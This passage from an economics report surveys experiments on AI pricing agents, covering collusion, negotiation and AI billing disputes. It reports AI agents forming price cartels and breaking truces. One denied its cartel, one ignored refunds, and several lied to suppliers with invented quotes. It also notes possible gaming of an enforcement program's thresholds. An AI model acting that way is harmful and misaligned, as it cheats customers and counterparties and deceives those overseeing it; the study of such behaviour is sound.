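Here $D$ is the profit from undercutting, $C$ the profit from colluding and $N$ the profit from competing. With the profits in the table, the threshold is 0.54 if undercutting is always detected, 0.70 if it is detected half the time and 0.92 if it is detected one time in ten.

All these conditions concern whether high prices can last once sellers have reached them. Charging 1.33 in every round is also an equilibrium, as are many prices in between. Experiments are needed to show which of these equilibria a set of pricing programs will reach.

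### From Q-learning to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment that started much of this research, using a two-seller version of the same market. Each seller's program learned by Q-learning. It kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given both sellers' prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes chose one at random, and updated the estimate for that price after seeing the resulting profit. The programs knew nothing about the market and could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to respond to an undercut by lowering their prices and then returning to the high price, much as the theory requires.

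Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that the pricing agents needed about a million rounds to learn. At one price change an hour, that would take more than a century.

Language models need far fewer rounds, perhaps because they start with some general knowledge of markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into the two-seller market for 300 rounds, told them to maximise long-run profit, and let them see recent prices and their own notes. According to Lee, prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds. The size of the increase depended on seemingly innocuous wording in the prompt, and the agents wrote in their notes of concern about price wars.

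Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations. They found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but did not change significantly when only one had. Frick puts the increase at almost a third and says it took a couple of years. Better demand estimates should also have helped a station that adopted the software alone, so the pattern suggests that the gain came from how the two programs responded to each other. But whether each program was deterring the other from undercutting, or both had just stopped trying to undercut, can't be determined from margins.

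### Learned punishment or faulty learning

A seller may keep its price high because it expects rivals to retaliate if it cuts the price, or because it has never discovered that a lower price would earn more. These cases call for different responses. Even a well-informed rival has a reason not to undercut the seller if doing so would start a price war. Without that threat, a firm with better software could charge less and take the customers, and competition might return without a regulator.

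Several economists suspect that faulty learning explains some of the famous results. Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) show that prices can look collusive because the programs explore too little. A program might try a low price a few times while its rival happens to be charging one too, earn little, and rarely try that price again. Asker and colleagues (2024) find that the algorithm's design matters, especially whether it also learns from what it would have earned at prices it did not charge.

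Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test directly whether sellers punish a rival for cutting its price. They copy a running market and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round. For example, both sellers might be charging 1.81 when one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy. If the other seller then charges 1.63 in the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, it has followed the whole cut. Following part of a cut is ordinary competition, since a seller that only maximised its current profit would follow 29% to 44% of it. Q-learners cut their own price by 1.3 times the forced cut, and the undercutter lost money, so on this test they do learn to punish.

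Of the nine prompted language models that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting prices, and only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Some other models moved to a different point between the competitive and monopoly prices when the researchers multiplied all amounts of money by ten. A change of currency unit gives a profit-maximising seller no reason to do that, so their prices were probably biased towards particular numbers.

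Tran and Yu also trained a very small language model against different rivals. After training against a rival that copied its last price, the model charged close to the monopoly price and never retaliated. When the rival kept undercutting instead, in four of nine training runs the model learned to match each cut. Playing against copies of themselves, both versions could get 96% of the way from competitive to monopoly profits, so an observer who saw only their profits could not have told them apart. But only the version that matched cuts would have made a large undercut unprofitable for a rival.

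Frick's results with newer learning algorithms are similarly mixed. Soft actor-critic, a neural-network method that can set any price within a range, reached high prices in about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years of hourly pricing. At that point, a forced undercut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, and in the rest the gain was usually tiny. The 36% may overstate how often the programs had learned to punish undercutting, because the figure was 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level and there was little to gain from undercutting. Another algorithm took only about 5,000 rounds to capture over 80% of the extra monopoly profit, by charging high prices whatever its rival did.

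Both explanations are therefore right about some programs. For customers the difference hardly matters until somebody tries to undercut.

### Four companies' models in one market

In most of these experiments, every seller uses the same algorithm. Real competitors may buy software built on different companies' models, so Lee ran the four-seller market with Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lee used the cheapest models each company offered in September 2026, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, and set their reasoning to the lowest available level. The results may not apply to stronger models, or to the same models with more reasoning.

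Lee tested 11 mixes of models in a market with four sellers. In four mixes all the sellers ran the same model, in six two models ran two sellers each, and in one each seller ran a different model. Lee ran each mix 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and told the agents to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw all four prices from the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profits, and two short notes it had written to itself. The agents could not communicate, did not know the demand formula, and received no advice about rivals.

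The collusion index in the table measures average profit over the last 50 rounds, on a scale from 0 (competitive profit) to 1 (joint-monopoly profit). A run counted as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
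| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Whether identical sellers colluded depended on the model. Claude markets usually settled on one price within 10 to 15 rounds, and 17 of the 20 ended with profits near the monopoly level. In half of the DeepSeek markets, sellers repeatedly undercut each other by one cent until prices were close to the competitive level. In the other half, prices stopped between 1.6 and 2.2.

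GPT's negative index reflects excessive prices rather than hard competition. In 14 of 20 runs, its sellers' prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so far above the monopoly price that most customers bought nothing. The sellers' notes contained rules for staying close to rivals' prices but no calculation of profit, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

Every Gemini seller in the experiment opened at exactly 3.00, and in four of the all-Gemini runs they all stayed there. At that price, each seller earns about 0.03 a round, less than half of what it would earn under competition. By Lee's demand formula, one seller could have cut its price to 1.80 and earned about 0.54 in the next round. Fear of a return to competition can't explain why none did, because even permanent competition would have paid them more. The agents described the outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but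 it was stable only in the sense that nobody changed the price, which was bad for the sellers as well as their customers.

Punishment for undercutting was also generally weak. Gemini and Claude sellers cut their own price after about half of new undercuts in the first 30 rounds, but after only about 20% in later rounds. Because they reacted so much less, the market stayed where it was after round 30.

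### What happened when the models were mixed

Mixing different models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect seemed to depend on which models were present. A market with two Gemini sellers and two DeepSeek sellers reached an index of 0.73, compared with 0.24 for an all-DeepSeek market. On average, Gemini started at a higher price than the other models did. It also stopped cutting at a higher price, and its partners tended to stop near that price. Claude had no such effect, and its markets with DeepSeek or GPT were less collusive than the average of the two corresponding same-model markets.

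Lee made seven such comparisons, and none remained statistically significant on the main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The clearest difference was in the market with one of each model, which was much less collusive than the average same-model market. Half of its runs ended near the competitive level. This difference was significant on a second test after correction, and two separate batches of runs gave nearly the same result.

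GPT consistently made prices much less likely to settle. Prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT, but in only 6 of 60 runs with two GPT sellers and two sellers using another model. GPT kept moving its prices towards its rivals' prices, the rivals responded to each change, and GPT then adjusted again.

The sellers that raised the market price earned less than those that priced just below them. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and earned about 0.15 a round, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and earned about 0.19. Gemini still earned nearly twice the competitive profit, so holding a high price was more profitable than competing. Economists have long predicted that followers would earn more, using models of price leadership in which the leader keeps the price up by giving up sales to its followers.

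In the pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee writes that the same order held in the market with one of each model, although Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek in the figures for that market. Models change every few months, and Lee doesn't expect this ranking to last. Regulators may face a longer-lasting problem, because the firm whose software pushed prices up would have gained relatively little, while the firm that gained most might never have raised its price.

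Customers did worst in the all-Gemini markets, where they were worse off on average than if a cartel had charged them 2.05. The mix of Gemini and Claude was about as bad for them as that cartel would have been. In the market with one of each, they kept 94% of the benefit of having competition instead of a monopoly.

### Why another study found that differences weaken collusion

Keppo and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that collusion between AI agents is fragile when the agents differ. Most of their markets had two sellers, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a joint-monopoly price of 1.92. The agents used a small open reasoning model from DeepSeek, and each set-up was run ten times for up to 1,000 rounds.

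| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both value the future | 1.80 | 22% |
| Only one values the future | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one can see the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 1.78 | 21% |

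The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they varied different things. Lee gave all sellers the same goal and information and varied the company behind the model. Keppo and colleagues mainly varied the goals, the information and the type of algorithm. Under the punishment condition, goals and information should matter, because a seller that optimizes only for the current round has a discount factor of zero, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices has difficulty detecting an undercut. In the test by Keppo and colleagues that was closest to Lee's, which paired two language models that differed only in size, the price barely fell.

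Mixing was also unlikely to raise prices in their experiments, because two identical, patient agents already colluded in all ten runs and almost any change was likely to weaken that collusion. Lee's same-model markets, by contrast, included poor colluders like DeepSeek, whose prices could rise when it was paired with a model that tended to price high. A third study, *Institutional AI*, paired models from different companies in a game about quantities instead of prices, and they colluded about as much as identical models did.

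Some of Keppo and colleagues' results are hard to explain by punishment alone. No threat can deter a seller that ignores the future, so one such seller should have brought the price down to 1.47. Instead, in a typical run, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. They earned roughly 0.26 and 0.30 a round by the demand formula, compared with 0.22 each under competition. The patient seller gained by keeping its price up despite being undercut, and its rival gained more, as Gemini's followers did.

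The Q-learner prevented any settlement. The language model held its price steady and wrote that it hoped to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner kept jumping between prices according to its table, and the language model eventually responded with price cuts of its own. The two agents did not meet the researchers' test for convergence in any of the 20 runs. The test required their prices to stay within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds.

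Adding sellers also weakened collusion, but less than Keppo and colleagues' percentages imply. With three, four and five identical agents, prices were 2.00, 1.63 and 1.51, which they report as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price. But they calculate all three markups from the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. Using the competitive price for each number of sellers (about 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31), the markups are 46%, 23% and 15%. The five sellers never converged, but their customers still paid noticeably more than they would have under competition.

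Keppo and colleagues repeated the main tests with GPT-5-mini, five runs each, and say that the pattern held, since prices fell when the agents differed. But two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 2.31, well above the joint-monopoly price. At 2.31, each would earn only about 0.24. When only one agent valued the future, the average price fell to 2.00, close to the joint-monopoly price. The difference between the agents lowered the price but probably moved it closer to what a cartel would choose.

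### Private channels, prohibitions and fines

Anthropic had three to eight AI agents sell goods they had bought at the same wholesale price, with each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they began colluding almost immediately, and one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". They colluded explicitly, as AI agents running simulated shops have done when forming cartels. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

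Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices are weak evidence of it, since sellers with the same costs and similar products also charge the same price when they compete. Judging whether the sellers colluded requires knowing how far the price was above the competitive level, but Anthropic's account gives neither price levels nor the number of runs. Lee's markets provide better evidence that sellers who see only each other's prices can keep them high.

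Cutting off private messages may therefore achieve little. Restricting what sellers know about each other's prices could do more, judging by the fall from 22% to 7% when one agent in Keppo and colleagues' study lost access to its rival's price history. The researchers connect this result to the US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The settlement targets the use of competitors' nonpublic information. Such a rule doesn't cover publicly displayed prices, which a rival's software can usually collect.

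Another option is to tell the agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* tested this in a simulated market where two firms choose how much of two products to make. The firms can collude by dividing the market, each largely leaving one product to the other. The researchers ran 90 trials under each of three regimes, using three models and all the pairings between them. Without any rules, 50% of trials ended in severe collusion, meaning production was far more specialised or concentrated than in the competitive equilibrium. With a written ban in each agent's prompt, the rate was 44.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average under the ban.

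External enforcement reduced severe collusion to 5.6%. A separate program that used no language model checked the firms' published quantities for signs of market division. It could issue warnings, take 35% to 100% of a round's profit in fines, and suspend a firm from the market. Firms that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits against later fines. Both agents saw notices of their current status in every round. Over the 90 trials, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. Fines change the punishment condition because they reduce the profit from colluding, so an agent that pursues only profit has a reason to compete whether or not the rule itself influences it.

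Yet prompts can work in other settings. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents in their pricing game to avoid collusion, two patient sellers lowered their average price from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost. Both studies used the same model, though they spell its name slightly differently, so the difference in results probably comes from the game or the wording of the prompt. A high price may be easier to recognise as collusion than a division of products, especially since each firm in the quantity game may have a legitimate cost advantage in one product. The pricing agents also overcorrected. At 1.04, each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so a firm would have little reason to give its software this instruction, and an outsider would struggle to check that it had.

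A weakness of the enforcement result is that the program penalised concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the researchers used to score collusion. Agents could therefore have improved their scores by staying just below the program's thresholds. The researchers acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests a real change in the market, but the fines account for part of that fall.

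## Agents that negotiate with each other

In the quantity game, fines changed the sellers' behaviour because a program outside the game could take away their profits. Agents that can talk to each other may try to manage without such a program by proposing terms, making promises and issuing threats in plain English. But an agreement lasts only if keeping it suits every side or someone enforces it. Anthropic ran an office market in which the organisers promised to honour every deal the agents struck. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how AI agents run businesses, runs simulated shops whose agents can break any promise they make to each other.

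### A week of trading among colleagues

For *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack for a week without consulting anyone. Afterwards, the employees met and handed over the goods.

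The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In the real version, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. A second version repeated this set-up. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned which version was real, and how the versions differed, only after completing a survey.

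### How a price divides the surplus

One listing was a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. The seller's agent suggested $75. The buyer's agent, whose owner had told it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another version of the market, with the same buyer and seller, a Haiku agent sold the bike for $38.

Either price could have left both the buyer and the seller better off. Suppose the seller would have accepted anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. A sale at any price in between produces a total gain of $50, which economists call the bargaining surplus, and the price determines how the two split it.

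| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | $35 | $15 | 70% |
| $55 | $25 | $25 | 50% |
| $38 | $8 | $42 | 16% |

In symbols, if $s$ is the lowest price the seller would accept and $b$ the highest the buyer would pay, then

$$p = s + \alpha\,(b - s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the seller's share. John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining selects the price that maximises the product of the two gains, $(p-s)(b-p)$, which gives $\alpha = 1/2$. Later versions let $\alpha$ vary and call it the seller's bargaining power. That labels the difference between $65 and $38 without explaining it.

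Opening offers are part of the explanation. The two bike agents settled halfway between the prices they had named, $75 and $55, rather than halfway between their owners' limits. If agents always do this, a seller who asks for $10 more gets $5 more, so each side is tempted to exaggerate, as the principals were when they set targets for the two regression agents. Competition among buyers also matters. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35.

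### What a stronger agent was worth

Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each figure is roughly an eighth of the average price, $20.05. People in the real market averaged between five and six deals each, so at those rates a weaker agent would have cost its owner about $14 over the week.

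Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap overstates what a Haiku buyer lost, because the two groups of deals probably involved different goods. Anthropic estimates the gap at $2.45 when it looks at comparable deals, and even that may be slightly too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. The Opus agents may have found trades nobody else would have made, or they may have got to the same trades first. The four versions of the market produced 782 deals altogether, with 186 in the all-Opus version that counted and an average of about 199 in the three that didn't. Two of those three contained Haiku agents. Weaker agents don't appear to have reduced total trade, which suggests that many of the deals they missed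 went to somebody else.

If people had to pay for their agents, each side would have a reason to buy the stronger one whatever the other side used, as long as it cost less than about $2.50 a deal. But if the two price effects are additive, an item sells for only 23 cents more between two Opus agents than between two Haiku agents. Both owners would pay for the upgrade and end up about where they started, much as Ana and Ben did when both their assistants bought priority.

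### What the participants noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for Opus agents' deals and 4.06 for Haiku agents'. Averages near the middle of such a scale can hide complaints in both directions, but other answers also suggested that participants saw little difference between the models. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance could easily produce that split, though a real preference would also be easy to miss with only 28 people.

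The survey let these people compare what their agents had done in all four markets, which ordinary customers can't do. Someone who would have accepted $30 for a bike and sells it for $38 normally has no parallel market to compare with, so they don't learn that it could have sold for $65.

Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference either. Sellers who gave them received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for that. The adjustment makes sense if those sellers owned better things, but if they asked for more because they were tough, it removes part of the effect being measured. Aggressive buyers paid no less, so their result doesn't have this ambiguity. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's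 prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

The participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues and spending money their employer had given them. One of them asked for an agent that would seem nice and not like a haggler. Both models came from Anthropic, which says it did not make the market especially competitive. The experiment was also a weak test of whether agreements hold. Each deal was a single exchange that Anthropic had promised to honour, so an agent could not profit by going back on it. One deal went through even though the agent had bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

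### Vending machines on the same street

Agents in Vending-Bench Arena have many chances to break promises. Arena is the competitive version of the test in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a language model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and answers customers' emails. In Arena, several models each run a machine at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

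The models have to bargain in both versions because the simulated suppliers try to get as much as they can and some are dishonest. Only Arena has rivals to make agreements with, so the single-agent test can't measure collusion.

The agents have been making price agreements since early 2026. In a February simulation, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and, months later in simulated time, denied it.

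In April, Opus 4.7 lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Vending-Bench Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was not a neutral witness, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted in negotiations were real, which supports part of his account.

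Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. A June round put it up against GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only one of the three to initiate price collusion, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Newer models were therefore not steadily less inclined to collude. The rivals also changed from round to round, which may have affected the results, since a model can form a cartel only if another agrees to join.

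### The July agreement at $2.15

In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent knew that its rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms, so it couldn't tell which model was which.

According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost $1.50 wholesale, and argued that they would all profit. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus sold no water that night and matched the $2.14 the next day. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and demanded that it intervene, fine Opus or disqualify Opus.

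To see why the promise was so fragile, suppose 30 people a day buy water. They all go to the cheapest machine, or split equally between the machines if prices are the same.

| Prices at the three machines | Daily profit |
|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $6.50 each |
| One charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $19.20 for the undercutter, nothing for the others |
| All charge $2.14 | $6.40 each |
| All charge $1.51 | $0.10 each |

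The undercutter gains $12.70 on the first day. If the others then match its price, it earns ten cents a day less than it would have under the agreement, so the gain would take 127 days to disappear. Matching a small cut, as Opus did, therefore barely punishes the undercutter. A price war at $1.51 would cancel the gain in two days, but the sellers who started the war would lose as much each day as the undercutter.

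Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. An agent that makes more agreements has more to break, so the counts alone don't show that Opus was the least reliable partner. Opus recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

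Opus broke more promises but didn't win the competition. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports average final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus's record of $11,182 comes from the single-agent test, although TechRepublic presents it as a result of the competition. Sol also treated customers better, paying $655 in refunds over the six games, compared with $8.54 for Opus.

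### An end date, no enforcement and one final score

The agents have a reason not to trust each other because the simulation ends after a year. In the example, undercutting on the last day earns an extra $12.70 and nobody can retaliate afterwards, so every agent should expect the others to do it. If the others will undercut on the last day whatever happens before, an agent has nothing to lose by undercutting the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. Ana's and Ben's assistants avoided this problem because they never knew which booking would be their last.

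If the argument held literally, Opus would also never have believed Sol. In practice, players often cooperate for a while in games with a known end, as the two RAND colleagues did in their hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Promises become less valuable as the end date approaches, but an early breach isn't inevitable.

Enforcement would have mattered more. Agents could report each other to the management, but TechRepublic says every complaint got the same automated reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon". Courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements either, so members of a real cartel have to punish each other through their own prices and orders. The lack of enforcement is good for customers, because if the management had upheld Sol's agreement, it would have been enforcing a minimum price against them.

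In the single-agent test, the model is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after one year. A dollar earned in January then counts as much as one earned in December, so an agent should be perfectly patient until the end approaches, which ought to help high prices last. But under this scoring, keeping a promise or paying a refund is worth only what it adds to the balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore customers' refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

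TechRepublic describes the Arena instruction differently, as telling each model to make more money than the others. If the agents understood their task that way, agreements would be much harder to sustain. When all three charge $2.15, they earn the same, but one that undercuts the others for a day gains a $19.20 lead. A price war afterwards costs everyone equally, so the lead remains. The threat of a price war therefore doesn't deter an agent whose only goal is rank, and the interaction is close to zero-sum even though all three sellers could earn more by cooperating.

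### Discounts that work like a contract

According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 began selling goods to its rivals and offered them discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted. It threatened a price war if they refused.

The discount needs no outside enforcement, because the seller can withdraw it at the next order if the buyer undercuts it. Suppose Opus saves a rival 20 cents a bottle on ten bottles a day. The rival gains $12.70 by undercutting for one day, but loses $2 on every day without the discount and is worse off within a week. Opus loses its earnings on those sales, which may be far less than a price war would cost it. Withdrawing the discount raises the rival's costs but not Opus's, so the threat also works on an agent that cares about rank.

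In June, Fable 5 had planned to go further by making a competitor depend on it for stock, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs quotes its reasoning as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This arrangement could be quite durable, because the weaker shop would have nowhere better to buy, but it would be closer to dominance than to an agreement that both sides would choose freely.

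### When talk changes what agents do

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and don't bind the sender. Other drivers can believe a driver who says she will keep left, because if they keep left too, doing so is also best for her. But if Ana's assistant says it won't pay for priority, the message tells Ben's assistant nothing, because Ana's earns more by paying however Ben's responds. If the two assistants expect to keep dealing with each other, talk can help them agree not to pay, but it can't supply the threat of retaliation that holds them to the agreement.

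The pricing experiments fit this fairly well. Anthropic's sellers, who could talk privately, agreed on minimum prices within a few rounds. Lee's Claude sellers settled on a price without talking, but took longer. Talking seems to have helped sellers coordinate faster, though the two markets differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Talk can also fail when the agents' interests are compatible. It mostly failed for the paired coding agents, even though they could have satisfied both users. Many of the truces in Anthropic's migration experiment had a firmer basis than the agents' promises to each other, because the agents had asked a human to decide.

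The three models in the September Arena round, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, made no price agreements. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, according to Andon Labs. The game still had an end date, a single score per agent and plenty of opportunity to talk, so the difference probably came from the models. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 in the single-agent test, but refusing to join cartels can't explain that, because the test has no rivals to collude with.

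Competing did not obviously leave the sellers worse off either. Their average balances in the four September games were $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7, or about $26,600 together. The July trio, which formed cartels, ended with about $17,600. Better models may explain the whole difference. Running the July models again without email would show more directly what their agreements were worth.

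Inc. Russia reports that Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson has warned against dismissing the results because the setting is artificial. But the researchers acknowledged that the July models knew they were in a simulation, and that the runs serve more as observations than as a firm basis for ranking models by reliability. Four or six games per round, each with only three agents, would be too few for such a ranking.

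### Inventing a better offer

The three September models refused to collude, but they all deceived their suppliers, and the deception worked. In one single-agent run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from its own supplier and failed to get. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price.

The lie changed how the two sides divided the surplus. A buyer who can get soda elsewhere for $1.35 a can will pay a new supplier up to $1.35. By claiming an alternative at $1.00, Opus 5.5 lowered its apparent limit by 35 cents, and the supplier gave up that much on every can for nothing in return. On another occasion, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as prices a previous distributor had charged for months.

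Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the company had caught lying to suppliers.

A supplier that learns to expect invented quotes can refuse to match any quote without proof, such as an invoice from the competitor. That would stop the bluff, but it would also prevent a buyer who has a genuine $1.00 offer and no invoice yet from using that offer to bargain.

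## Hospital and insurer AI contesting the same bills

American health insurers routinely demand proof before paying. When a hospital sends a bill, the insurer can ask for records, refuse to pay, or pay for a simpler case than the hospital described, and the hospital can appeal. Both sides now use AI for this work. Like Ana and Ben, they want opposite outcomes, but both would gain from a less costly dispute.

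Nobody can rerun real hospital billing disputes or read the reasoning of the AI systems involved, the way Andon Labs could with its games. Most of the published figures come from hospitals, insurers or firms with a financial stake in the business.

### From the consultation to the appeal

Insurers usually pay one sum for a whole hospital stay, depending on its category (called a diagnosis-related group). Many categories have tiers, and a secondary diagnosis can move a stay to a higher one. A hospital can earn more for a birth, for instance, if the mother also had anaemia from losing blood, because she presumably needed more care. With AI on both sides, a bill can go through these steps:

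1. An "ambient scribe" listens to the doctor and patient and drafts a medical note.
2. Coding software searches the note, laboratory results and the rest of the patient's record for conditions that the hospital can bill for, and proposes codes for them.
3. The codes put the stay in a category and tier, and the hospital sends the claim.
4. The insurer's software audits the claim. The insurer then pays it, denies it, or "downcodes" it, which means paying at a lower tier.
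5. The hospital accepts the decision or appeals, and on appeal the insurer may reverse it.

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), a brief based on insurers' data, covers hospitals' role in these billing disputes. Gale (2026) reports that insurers use AI to automate audits and issue denials.

A similar exchange can happen before treatment if the insurer requires prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) discussed both processes with federal officials and executives from hospitals, insurers, developers and investment firms. According to PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), hospitals' tools draft justifications, fill in forms and write appeals, while insurers' tools sort and assess the requests. Several participants had seen "bot wars", in which automated replies multiply the messages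 about a single request, and one healthcare provider complained that bots keep asking questions.

### What the insurers' association estimates

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) represents 31 insurers, which stand to gain if regulators and employers believe that hospitals overbill. In March 2026 BCBSA estimated that about $2.3 billion of spending "may be tied to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding practices". At least $1.67 billion of that was for outpatient care and $663 million for hospital stays.

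Wennberg and colleagues estimated what hospital stays would have cost in 2024–25 if the share in complex tiers had remained at its 2022–23 level. They attribute about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member to the shift towards complex tiers. But this method counts every such shift, including any caused by sicker patients, and doesn't use data on which hospitals had AI. The evidence linking the shift to AI consists of its timing, surveys of hospitals and vendors' own announcements. Coding was also already moving upwards before generative AI. A federal inspector found a sustained trend towards higher-severity billing from 2014 to 2019 in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

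Their evidence on childbirth is better, because anaemia after heavy bleeding is commonly treated with blood transfusion, which also appears in the claims. The table compares hospitals where the share of births coded with this anaemia grew by more than 30% against all other hospitals.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anaemia coded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
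| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion given | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia coded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion given | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals began at half the others' rate, so at first they may have been recording cases they used to miss. That explanation gets harder to believe once their rate passes 8%. These hospitals were also chosen for their fast growth, so the group was certain to show growth.

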